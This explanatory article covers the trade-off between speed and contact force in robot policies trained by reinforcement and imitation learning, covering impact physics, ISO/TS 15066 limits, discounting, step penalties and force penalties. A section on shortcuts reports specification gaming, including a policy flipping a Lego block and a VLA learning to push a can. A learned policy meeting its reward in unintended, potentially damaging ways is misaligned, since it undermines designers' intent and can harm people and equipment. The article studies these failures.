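# Speed and safety in robots trained by reinforcement and imitation learning

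## How robots learn to act, and why speed can break things

In robot learning, a machine learns its behaviour by trial and error or from recorded human examples, whereas an older factory robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed. Researchers usually judge the result by how often the robot finishes its task and how long it takes. Neither measure includes how hard the robot pushes on what it touches. Contact force rises with speed, so training that makes a robot quicker can also make it break more things unless some part of the system limits the force.

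Many laboratories test robots by having them plug in a connector, which shows the problem on a small scale. Suppose a robot arm already holds a USB plug and has to push it into a socket. If the arm moves slowly, it senses a sideways force when the plug touches the rim, shifts a fraction of a millimetre and presses until the plug is in. If it moves fast, it covers the last few centimetres in one stroke and, with good aim, finishes in a second. But if the aim is a millimetre off, the plug hits the housing at full speed. The impact then damages a pin or the housing, loosens the gripper's hold on the plug or, after enough repetitions, damages the gears in the wrist.

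A robot cannot solve this problem by avoiding force altogether. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) gives two reasons why plugs are hard to insert: an error of 1 mm can make the robot fail consistently, and friction between plug and socket means the robot has to push firmly even when the plug is well aimed. *RL Token* (2026) reports that hesitant contact with Ethernet plugs typically leaves the connector caught on the housing.

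Published insertion times vary widely. *Contact Harness* (2026) lets general-purpose vision-language models, the kind behind chat assistants, steer an arm. On a real PC, all 30 trials succeeded, averaging 96 seconds for a power-cord plug and 147 seconds for USB-A. The robot in *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2021), trained to insert plugs as quickly as possible, put an HDMI plug into a moving socket in 1.09 seconds on average and did not fail in 1,637 attempts. Two people doing the same task by hand averaged 1.04 seconds. These times don't directly compare the methods, because the tasks differ and the slower times include waiting for a remote model to respond.

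### Learning to insert a plug

These robots learn a *policy*, a function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In a plug-insertion task, the input might be two camera images from the wrist, the joint angles and a force reading. The output is a small movement of the gripper, and this repeats many times a second. One attempt at the task is an *episode*. In the plug task of *Event2Reward* (2026), an episode begins with the plug already in the gripper, succeeds once the plug sits fully in the socket, and lasts at most 190 steps.

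*Reward* is the number that scores what happened. *eRLT* (2026), which deals with USB plugs and motherboard ribbon cables, uses a very simple reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise. A human operator decides whether the episode succeeded. Attempts typically take about 20 seconds, and the operator declares a timeout at roughly one and a half times the usual duration. An insertion that scrapes the contacts on the way in earns the same reward as a clean one.

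*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. After each attempt, the training algorithm makes actions that led to reward more likely and other actions less likely. Most RL algorithms also use a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives after T steps is worth γ^T at the start. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for inserting a plug is worth 0.38 if the robot finishes at step 95 and 0.15 if it finishes at step 190.

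*Imitation learning* doesn't use a reward. A person repeatedly guides the arm through the insertion while the system records images, forces and movements, and training fits the policy to the recordings. In the simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current image and force reading. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) reports an average success rate above 90% with this method on the sort of connector found in a car door, using one grayscale camera and a force-torque sensor.

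Reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation learning are easiest to compare on speed when one team tests both on the same task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this with a robot that picks up a USB plug and inserts it. After two and a half hours of training, the RL policy succeeded every time and took 6.7 seconds. The imitation policy, trained with the same amount of human demonstration and correction, succeeded in 26% of attempts and took 13.4 seconds. The comparison covers success rate, cycle time and training time, but not force.

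Much recent work starts from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "plug in the charger" and outputs robot actions. *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales this kind of model up to 552 billion parameters. Its robot plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials under familiar conditions and 8 of 15 under unfamiliar ones. The median time to insert the plug was 58.1 seconds, compared with 81.2 seconds for a smaller model called π0.5.

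VLAs commonly predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. In *RL Token*, where a small RL policy refines the output of a VLA, each chunk holds 140 numbers, 14 for each of ten time steps. At 30 steps a second, a chunk would last a third of a second. A robot that executes the whole chunk doesn't respond to anything it senses during that time, which is a long time once a plug has touched a socket.

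### What counts as efficient, and what counts as damage

*Throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, is a measure of efficiency that accounts for failures, which task time leaves out. In the USB comparison above, if every attempt took the average time and resetting the scene took none, the RL policy would complete about 537 insertions an hour and the imitation policy about 70. The gap is nearly eightfold, though the arm moved only twice as fast, because the imitation policy also failed more often.

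Damage is harder to define because it can affect different things. A robot can wear down its gear teeth, overload its force sensors or bend its fingers. It can also bend a pin on a connector it is handling, crush a nearby fruit, scratch a panel or injure people. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) trace such harm both to the brief spike in force when contact begins and to steady pressing afterwards. In practice, they define safety as limits on the size of the force, how quickly it changes and its total impulse, with tighter limits for fragile regions. One example is an instruction to keep the force on a cable below 5 N, roughly the weight of half a kilogram.

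Some of this damage doesn't show up in the success rate. An insertion still counts as a success if it shortens the life of a gearbox or leaves a hairline crack in the housing. Rare failures also add up. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether those mistakes lead to a retry or an injury depends largely on the force involved, so many experiments record *peak contact force*, the largest force between the robot and whatever it touches during one attempt.

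### Speed, force and energy

The basic relation needs only a moving mass and a spring. Let a robot with *effective mass* m (defined below) run at speed v into a fixed, springy surface of stiffness k, meaning that the surface pushes back with k newtons for every metre of compression. The energy of motion is ½mv². At the moment of greatest compression x the robot has stopped and the spring holds all of that energy:

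½mv² = ½kx²

The force at that moment is F = kx, and substituting gives

F = v√(mk)

Peak force therefore grows in proportion to speed, while energy grows with its square. For an effective mass of 2 kg and a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, doubling the speed from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s raises the peak force from 79 to 158 N and the energy from 0.06 to 0.25 joules. Stiffness has a weaker effect. Making the surface ten times as stiff raises the force at 0.25 m/s to 250 N, a little over three times as much.

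The formula leaves out the force of the motors, which keep pushing after contact during an insertion. If they push with a constant force P, the same energy argument gives a peak force of P + √(P² + v²mk). In the example, a steady push of 20 N raises the peak from 79 N to about 102 N. Friction and damping lower the peak because they absorb some of the energy before it reaches the spring.

In this model, the force peaks (π/2)√(m/k) seconds after first contact, or about 10 milliseconds in the example, regardless of speed. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so the force may have peaked and fallen again before the policy receives an image of the collision. Faster force sensors have limited benefit. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, in *Safe Robot Reflexes*, treat the first phase of an impact as effectively beyond control, because the masses and springiness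 of the two bodies determine the force before a controller can act. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) similarly concludes that methods that detect contact from motor currents and then stop the robot react too late to do much about the first spike. The remaining options are to approach slowly or to build the robot light and soft.

Effective mass is the share of the robot's inertia that takes part in a collision at a given point and in a given direction. A blow to the gripper has to slow the hand and forearm but hardly involves the base, and a stretched-out arm behaves differently from a folded one. The usual expression is

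1/m = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

where u is the direction of impact, M describes the inertia of the joints, and J (the Jacobian) converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Safety engineers often use a cruder rule instead: half the mass of all the moving parts, plus the payload. For the Franka arm, a light research robot that appears in many learning experiments, the crude rule gives 5.5 kg. The full calculation gave Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, 2.9 kg for the pose and direction they tested.

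Speed also causes harm that the impact formula leaves out. An arm lags behind the position its controller commands. With a lag of 10 milliseconds, the gap is 2.5 mm at 0.25 m/s and 5 mm at 0.5 m/s. On a curved approach, part of that gap becomes sideways error, and one millimetre can determine whether the task succeeds. Stopping distance grows faster than speed. With a reaction time of one camera frame and braking at 5 m/s², an arm travels another 15 mm from 0.25 m/s and 42 mm from 0.5 m/s. A faster arm also gets less visual information. Over the last centimetre before the socket, it gets six camera frames at 0.05 m/s but may get none at 0.5 m/s.

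However, moving slowly does not guarantee low force. Zhang and colleagues point out that telling an arm to reach a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces, however gently it gets there. In their example, a rigid arm whose target lies 1 mm behind the surface presses with 50 N. A compliant arm, which yields when something pushes back, presses less hard for the same position error.

### How hard a robot may touch a person

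The main published limits for robot contact with people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with workers. One of its four operating modes, *power and force limiting*, lets a moving robot touch a person as long as force and pressure stay below a limit for that body part. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits to research at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. Since tissue tolerates a short knock better than a long squeeze, the specification allows twice the force for contacts under half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the limit stays the same.

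The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot installations, adopted these limits unchanged as its Annex M. It also dropped the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only a whole application, meaning a particular arm and tool doing a particular job, can now count as collaborative. This change matters for a robot holding a plug, because the specification forbids sharp contact shapes. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* cites a classification that treats an effective contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. The metal end of a USB-A plug measures about 12 by 4.5 mm, which is roughly that area, so an arm with well-rounded links can fail to meet the requirement because of the plug it is holding.

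Turning a force limit into a speed limit takes the impact formula with one addition. A person who can move away takes up part of the motion, so the mass in the formula becomes μ, where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body, and the permitted speed is

v = F_max / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the published values for the face, which are a force of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 4.4 kg. With the Franka arm at 5.545 kg, the reduced mass μ is 2.45 kg, and μk is about 184,000. Dividing 65 by the square root of μk, 429, gives a speed of 0.15 m/s. At that speed the face absorbs about 0.03 joules, roughly the energy of a three-gram coin that has dropped one metre.

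The same calculation for the hand uses force limits of 140 N for sustained pressure and 280 N for a brief knock, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 0.6 kg. The result depends heavily on whether the person can pull away. A trapped body part cannot recoil, so the calculation has to include the robot's whole mass.

| Contact with the Franka arm | Force limit | Mass in the formula | Permitted speed |
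|---|---|---|---|
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 2.45 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Face, trapped | 65 N | 5.55 kg | 0.10 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.54 kg | 1.39 m/s |
| Hand, trapped, brief-contact limit | 280 N | 5.55 kg | 0.43 m/s |
| Hand, trapped, sustained-contact limit | 140 N | 5.55 kg | 0.22 m/s |

Two of these rows describe the same trapped hand, and the specification does not make clear which applies. Kirschner and colleagues traced the problem to its definitions, which distinguish contacts in one place by whether the person can recoil and in another also by how long the force lasts. A brief impact on a trapped hand fits neither category properly. They then tested the formula on four commercial arms, using a measuring device in place of the hand. Each arm moved at about the speed the formula allows for a trapped hand under the 280 N limit, which was 0.28 to 0.40 m/s depending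 on the arm. At the contact point closer to the base, all four exceeded the limit, with peaks of 289, 316, 368 and 427 N. Farther out, the peaks ranged from 228 to 292 N. Using the more exact effective mass for the Franka arm raised the permitted speed to 0.55 m/s and the measured force to as much as 413 N. For contact with a person's back, the formula was mostly too cautious and slowed the robot unnecessarily.

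So the formula gives a speed at which to start testing, but it is a poor guarantee of safety. Testing is also slow. Kirschner and colleagues put it at a little over five hours for three contact points and two body parts, and it has to be repeated after any change to the robot's workplace.

Caution also slows the robot's work, and much of the speed that a factory gives up for safety is lost because the robot lacks information about where people are. A robot that cannot determine which part of a person it might hit has to keep to the speed limit for hitting a face, and if it cannot rule out trapping someone, to the limit for a trapped face. That limit is 0.10 m/s everywhere for the Franka arm. Using the more exact mass, Zanella and colleagues calculate that the limit would average 1.55 m/s, over ten times as fast, if the robot had information that only the chest was in reach and that the person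 could step back.

The limits also cover only part of the danger, the onset of pain in a collision. Vorndamme and colleagues note that most injuries in practice, and especially deaths, come from the crushing phase that follows the first impact. An arm that freezes on contact can keep someone pinned. A single energy figure does not replace the force limits either. In a second article, *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) argue that an energy budget works well as a check before contact and relates sensibly to injury, but is of little use for assessing prolonged contact or pain, which depends on how concentrated the contact is. None of these numbers protects the plug, because a force that a hand tolerates easily can ruin a connector.

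### Humanoids in late 2026

All of this assumes an arm fixed in place, which brakes can hold still if it loses power. A walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The proposal for a new ISO standard identified a gap in the existing rules: those for driverless trucks exclude balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites. The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee stage by mid-2026 and covers only workplaces that keep the public out. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so a finished text is unlikely before 2028.

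Safety standards cover home robots less well. The published scope of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and places open to the public. The twelve-year-old requirements for personal care robots are being updated, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) describes a proposal that covers hazard identification and risk assessment without setting limits or test methods. China's industry ministry wants at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), but its plan was a draft open for comment until late September.

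Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that humanoid shipments will rise from some 2,500 in 2024 to about 82,000 in 2026. In September, Agility Robotics presented a humanoid for work close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. When a person comes round the corner, the robot drops to its knees, which leaves it less far to fall. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, compared this reaction to cowering.

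## Why reward pushes a policy towards fast and risky behaviour

A limit on force or speed affects a policy during training only if someone builds it into the reward, the simulator or the controller. The usual rewards do not include such a limit, and several of their features push a policy towards fast and risky behaviour. Fixing one of these features does not fix the others.

### Discounting

Researchers use a discount factor mainly because it keeps the sum of future rewards finite and makes training more stable. It also makes later success worth less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.366 after 100 steps and 0.134 after 200. Suppose a slow strategy always succeeds in 200 steps, while a fast one takes 100 steps but sometimes fails and gets no reward. The fast strategy scores higher on average if it succeeds in more than 0.134/0.366, or 37%, of attempts.

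A strategy that saves n steps scores higher than a slower one whenever the ratio of its success rate to the slower one's exceeds γ^n. The table gives the failure rate at which the fast strategy loses its advantage if the slow one never fails.

| Steps saved | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 9.5% |

These figures are per step, not per second. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the reward by about 10% for each second of delay at 10 steps a second, and by 39% at 50 steps a second. An engineer who speeds up the control loop but keeps the same discount factor therefore penalises delay much more heavily, perhaps without meaning to.

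Other researchers want this effect. *SpeedAug* (2025) describes a discount factor below 1 and a time penalty as the two standard ways to make RL turn a slow imitation policy into a faster one. Discounting probably also explains part of the USB result in the previous section, where the RL policy took half as long as the imitation policy. The reward in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* covers only task completion and, in tasks that involve grasping, a small penalty for needless gripper movements, so it does not reward speed directly.

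*Res-HIL* (2026) tested the same human-in-the-loop method on five other tasks. The method's successful attempts at the three insertion tasks averaged 2.04 to 2.65 seconds, the fastest of all the methods, but it solved neither of the two cable tasks.

### A penalty for every step

A time penalty subtracts a fixed amount, such as 1, from the reward for every step until the robot finishes. Suppose the reward also subtracts D whenever the robot breaks something. A strategy that saves 100 steps per attempt but breaks something once in 1,000 attempts gains 100 per attempt and loses D/1,000 on average. It scores higher than the slower, safe strategy unless D is at least 100,000.

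That number is modest in practice, even next to a penalty of 1. At 50 steps a second, the 100,000 steps saved over the 1,000 attempts amount to 33 minutes. If replacing the broken part stops the robot for an hour, the risky strategy loses more time than it saves, even before counting the price of the part. The reward doesn't include this lost time because it covers only the time until the attempt ends.

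Step penalties can also make early failure score higher than success. If each step scores −1 and dropping the plug ends the attempt with no further penalty, a drop at step 20 scores −20, while a careful insertion that takes 200 steps scores −200. Designers therefore add a separate penalty for failure, and its size determines how much time the policy must save to offset a given loss of reliability. With a failure penalty of 10,000, saving 100 steps per attempt offsets one extra failure in every 100 attempts.

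### Damage that the reward leaves out

These calculations assume that the reward either counts damage as failure or penalises it, but often it does neither. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that might spill coffee on the carpet or run over a cat. If the designer rewards only fast delivery, the policy that earns the most reward may cause such accidents, and there are too many possible accidents to list them all for each task.

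In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that leaves out force. In simulation, an arm reaches for a small object on a person's palm. They model the palm as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. The simplest reward subtracts the remaining distance at every step, which works much like a step penalty, and adds 500 when the gripper arrives, however hard it lands. The resulting policy pressed on the hand with more than 50 N in 52% of attempts. Adding a term that rewards gentle contact and penalises force above 50 N reduced that share to 13% without changing the completion time.

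So most of the hard contacts in this task did not make the robot any faster. The policy landed hard because hard and soft landings earned the same reward. The 50 N threshold marks discomfort and is well below the 140 N and 280 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for the hand, so the 52% is a rate of unpleasant contacts and is only weak evidence about injuries.

The omission is easy to overlook in simulation because many simulators treat parts as rigid bodies. They calculate the force of a collision, but the part is never damaged. Rah and Oh (2026), in *FORGE-plus*, had to add breakage themselves because none of the assembly benchmarks they used represents the fragility of individual parts. They gave each simulated plastic gear a hidden breaking force of around 38 N and counted the gear as broken once the peak contact force exceeded it. *FORGE* (2024), the method they extended, limits force because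 too much can damage parts or make them slip, but it tunes the limit for the highest success rate. Rah and Oh argue that this tuning is right only for parts that can't break.

They also tried a recovery strategy that presses harder after a failed insertion, taken from earlier work in which nothing could break. Their version raised the force by 25% after each failure. With one gripper it broke 96% of the fragile gears, and with the other it broke none but never succeeded. The timing of the release in the training examples also affected how many gears broke. When the examples released the gear 20 steps after it was fully seated, the arm kept pressing in the meantime and broke 36% of the fragile gears. When they released it after 5 steps, all 256 test attempts succeeded.

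### Shortcuts

A policy can also earn the reward in a way the designer never considered. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples of behaviour that meets the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, from a 2017 experiment, an arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up and stacking it, the policy flipped it over so that the bottom face was on top, which did no harm.

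A more recent case is harder to classify. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model in simulation with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. One task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down, but after RL training the policy pushed the can across the table. It also learned to push in a task that involved placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut" and present it as a discovery comparable to the new reasoning patterns that RL produces in language models.

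Pushing the can was unintended in that no demonstration contained it, but it did put the can in the instructed place. Li and colleagues describe the new solution as more efficient and report no harm from it, but they also don't report contact forces. With a real can, the risk of harm would depend on details that the reward leaves out, such as whether the can is open, how easily it tips over and what else is in its path. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and admit that there is no objective way to distinguish the two.

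This case is weaker evidence about speed than it appears, because the 0-or-1 reward has no step penalty. A slow success earns as much as a fast one, provided it comes before the episode's step limit. Pushing may have spread simply because it worked more often. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2% for the model that started with 1,000 demonstrations. The result does show that training on outcomes can discard how a task was demonstrated, including any care the demonstrator took.

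### Averages and rare disasters

Standard RL maximises the average return, so penalising damage does not by itself make a policy avoid disasters. Suppose a careful strategy always incurs 200 step-penalties, while a risky one incurs 100 in 999 attempts out of 1,000 and 99,000 in the remaining one. The risky strategy averages 198.9, so it scores slightly better. Economists would call this preference risk-neutral because it depends only on the mean. Anyone who wants a hard limit on damage has to state it separately, for example as a constraint budget.

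Rare damage may also never appear in the training data. A policy that breaks something once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of getting through 300 attempts without breaking anything. If that happens, the size of the penalty for damage makes no difference, because the training algorithm never applies it. Doubling the number of attempts to 600 only lowers the chance of seeing no damage to 55%.

### Why the fastest plan uses full power

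Time pressure also affects the way a robot moves. Suppose an arm has to carry a plug 20 cm, starting and ending at rest, and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². The quickest plan is to accelerate as hard as possible for the first 10 cm and brake equally hard for the last 10 cm. The arm reaches 1 m/s halfway and finishes in 0.4 seconds. Control engineers call this switching between extremes *bang-bang control*.

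Such a plan has no margin for error. If the socket is 1 cm closer than the robot's estimate, the plug hits it at 0.32 m/s instead of coming to rest. With the effective mass of 2 kg and stiffness of 50,000 N/m from the earlier example, the impact force peaks at 100 N. Halving the acceleration adds 0.17 seconds to the movement and lowers the peak to 71 N.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, explains why extremes win more generally. Let a be the action, which can take any value from −1 to 1, and let the state s change at the rate f(s) + g(s)a. At each moment, the best action is the one that maximises

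H = r(s) − c(a) + pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)a)

Here r(s) is the reward for being in the current state, c(a) is the cost of effort, and p measures how much a small change in the state would add to future reward. If there is no effort cost, the action appears only in pᵀg(s)a. This term is linear in a, so the best action is +1 or −1 except when pᵀg(s) is zero. If the cost is proportional to the size of the action, the best action can also be 0, which means switching the power off. With a quadratic cost, a², the peak is at a = pᵀg(s)/2, which often lies inside the interval, so moderate actions can be best. A reward for success combined with a penalty per step includes no effort cost.

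Trained policies behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested four RL algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole on a cart. The policies could choose any action between the limits, but on several tasks the ones the researchers examined kept choosing values at the limits. On a pole task whose reward included a penalty for effort, the policy used full power to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it there. When the researchers retrained the policies with only the two extreme actions available, performance hardly changed on most tasks.

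Penalising effort can also hurt performance. In tasks with rare rewards, an action penalty left the ordinary policies with a return of zero, because they learned to save effort before they had learned how to get any reward. On a four-legged running task, penalties made the motion smoother but could lower performance on the original reward.

All of these experiments ran in simulation and measured actions and returns, not contact forces. The bang-bang policies handled sensor noise and delays about as well as the others, perhaps because the robot's inertia smooths out sudden switches. Seyde and colleagues warn that such switching could wear out real hardware. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), written by researchers who work with real robots, also notes that jerky motion may damage gearboxes and actuators, and that a walking robot left to learn freely may settle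 on a jerky gait. In plug insertion, a lower-level controller often carries out the policy's actions. An extreme action then means the highest speed that controller permits, not full motor power.

### RECAP, a reward that counts steps

RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies a step penalty to a large VLA on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used it to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The reward at each step is

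- −1 while the attempt is still going on;
- 0 at the last step, if the attempt succeeded;
- −C_fail at the last step, if it failed, where C_fail is a large constant.

There is no discount factor, so the total reward for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took.

A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. It effectively estimates how many steps remain until success, and gives a very low value where failure is likely. This helps to trace a failure back to its cause. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and then struggles to insert it. The mistake was the grasp, so with a good value function the predicted value drops there, before the robot tries to insert the holder.

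The training algorithm compares the predictions before and after 50 steps, which is one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps at the start and 930 at the end. The robot has come 70 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, and this gain of 20 steps is the *advantage* of the action. RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, except that corrections by a human operator always get the positive label. It then trains the VLA on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra text input. When the robot runs on its own, the system always supplies the positive label, so the VLA produces the kind of action that went with that label in training. Amin and colleagues call this *advantage conditioning*.

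The threshold can be used to control the robot's speed. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they tightened it so that only about 10% did. A separate setting strengthens the label's influence when the robot runs. They kept this setting moderate because high values push actions towards the edge of what the policy has learned and can cause "overly aggressive motions".

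The results were strong on the measures the company chose. After practising on the robot, the model had more than double its earlier throughput for espresso and the varied laundry, and its failure rate fell by about half. On T-shirts and shorts, where success was already close to its maximum, two rounds of practice still raised throughput by 50%. Throughput for box assembly fell after the first round and doubled after the second. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

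The evaluation measured throughput and success, but not force or damage. Some kinds of damage counted indirectly, because spilling the coffee or dropping the filter holder made an espresso attempt a failure, and human raters judged the quality of each attempt before deciding whether it was a success. But a robot that slammed the filter holder into the machine and finished two seconds earlier would have scored better, as long as the coffee was fine. The value function doesn't correct for this either. It learns a distribution of possible outcomes, divided into 201 bins, which could in principle be used to avoid actions with a small chance of disaster, but RECAP uses only the mean.

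### When failure teaches caution

The evidence that reward makes policies fast is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them forceful. Several teams have measured shorter task times on real robots, while the clearest force measurements here come from the simulated hand in *ContactRL*. Speed and reliability can also improve together, as they did in RECAP, where most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. A robot that fumbles and retries is slow as well as unreliable, so time pressure removes some clumsiness.

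In some tasks, too much force also causes failure. When a robot inserts a memory card into a motherboard, pressing slightly too hard tilts the card in the gripper and the insertion fails. Rewarding only success therefore favours pressing gently. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, the robot installed a memory card, a solid-state drive and a USB cable without damaging them, and the computer booted afterwards. The reward was not the only cause, because a low-level controller limited the force during training and people stepped in to correct the robot.

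Treating damage as failure can have the same effect. *SpikeATac* (2025) describes a robot hand with sensitive tactile fingers that handles a fragile paper object. The original policy quickly crushed the object. After RL fine-tuning on the real hand, using human labels of good and bad moments in the recordings, the policy could handle the object for a long time without damaging it. *FIERCE* (2026) uses a learned estimate of failure risk instead of human labels at every moment. On two real tasks, its fast policies averaged 92% success with a penalty for predicted failure and 85% without it. These figures come from a single training seed, and the paper does not fully document the number of test attempts, so the seven-point gap is only suggestive.

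A policy therefore learns caution from failure if excessive force causes failures that the reward registers, and causes them often enough to outweigh the time saved. A connector that survives 200 rough insertions and cracks on the next one does not meet that condition. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fast strategy that saves 10 steps and breaks 5% of the parts does not meet it either. According to the table above, it would have to break nearly 10% before the slower strategy scored higher.

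Failure can also be so common that a policy learns nothing from it. RL needs some randomness in its actions to find better ones, but Rah and Oh found that even a small amount broke 40 of 64 fragile gears, and only 1 insertion in 320 succeeded. Nine training runs with that gripper never got a gear into place. With a different gripper, the same type of training produced a policy that succeeded in all 200 attempts and broke nothing. A heavy penalty on force can also prevent a policy from learning the task. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a policy that meets the penalty before it has ever earned the task reward may learn to avoid all contact.

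## Penalising force and ending the attempt at a limit

A designer who wants a gentler policy can penalise force in the reward or end the attempt when the force gets too high. Both methods work with ordinary RL algorithms, but the designer has to choose the size of the penalty or the force limit. A bad choice can leave the policy as rough as before or stop it from touching anything.

### What a newton costs in seconds

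A typical reward for plug insertion has four terms. At each step the policy receives

r = S·[plug inserted] − c − β·max(0, F − F_limit) − λ‖a − a_prev‖²

S is the bonus for success, and c is the penalty for each time step. β is the penalty for each newton above the limit, and λ scales the penalty for an abrupt change from the previous action a_prev to the current action a. Multiplying all four weights by ten leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged, so only their ratios matter.

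Suppose the robot takes 50 steps a second, with S = 500, c = 1 and β = 0.1. The time penalty is 50 per second, and pressing 10 N above the limit adds another 50 per second. Pressing that hard therefore lowers the total penalty if it more than halves the time.

Short impacts add a much smaller penalty. The example collision in the first section lasts about 20 milliseconds, or one step. If it exceeds the limit by 100 N for that step, the penalty is 10, the same as for taking a fifth of a second longer. A policy that saves a quarter of a second by slamming the plug into the socket therefore earns a higher total reward. The penalty depends on excess force multiplied by time, but a connector pin may break at the peak force. Squaring the excess force helps. With a weight of 0.01 on the square, exceeding the limit by 10 N still adds 1 per step, but the 100 N collision now adds 100, the same as taking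 two seconds longer.

Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, publish a full set of reward weights. They train a policy that sits between a planner and the motors and softens the planner's commands on contact. Holding the exact position and orientation earns 0.35 per step. Each newton above the force limit subtracts 0.04, so about 8 N too much cancels the whole tracking reward. A position error of 2.5 cm subtracts 0.018, the same as just under half a newton of excess force. Moving the hand at 1 m/s subtracts only 0.001. These weights penalise force heavily and speed very little, although the calculation averages the force over each 20-millisecond step, which flattens short peaks.

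Their reward also keeps position tracking from conflicting with the force limit. If the planner commands a position inside a solid surface, the policy is rewarded for reaching the nearest position where the force stays within the limit. In a simulated box-lifting task, the planner commanded two hands to close up to 17.5 cm too far. The force on the palms stayed at or below the 2 N limit, while it rose steadily with a controller that followed the commands directly. When a real arm inserted a peg with 0.02 mm of clearance, the method more than halved the estimated mean force and raised success from at most 22% to between 36% and 58%.

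*FORGE* shows how a force penalty affects task time. Its policy receives the force limit as an input, and training varies that limit between 5 and 10 N, so an operator can change the limit after training without retraining the policy. β is 0.2 for a peg and 0.05 for gears and nuts. *FORGE* also trained policies without the penalty and ran them on the real robot at the same controller stiffness, with 45 trials per task.

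| Task | Force penalty | Success | Time | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | No | 71% | 2.9 s | 16.6 N |
| Peg | Yes | 84% | 2.8 s | 12.8 N |
| Gear | No | 73% | 3.1 s | 15.7 N |
| Gear | Yes | 98% | 3.1 s | 15.1 N |

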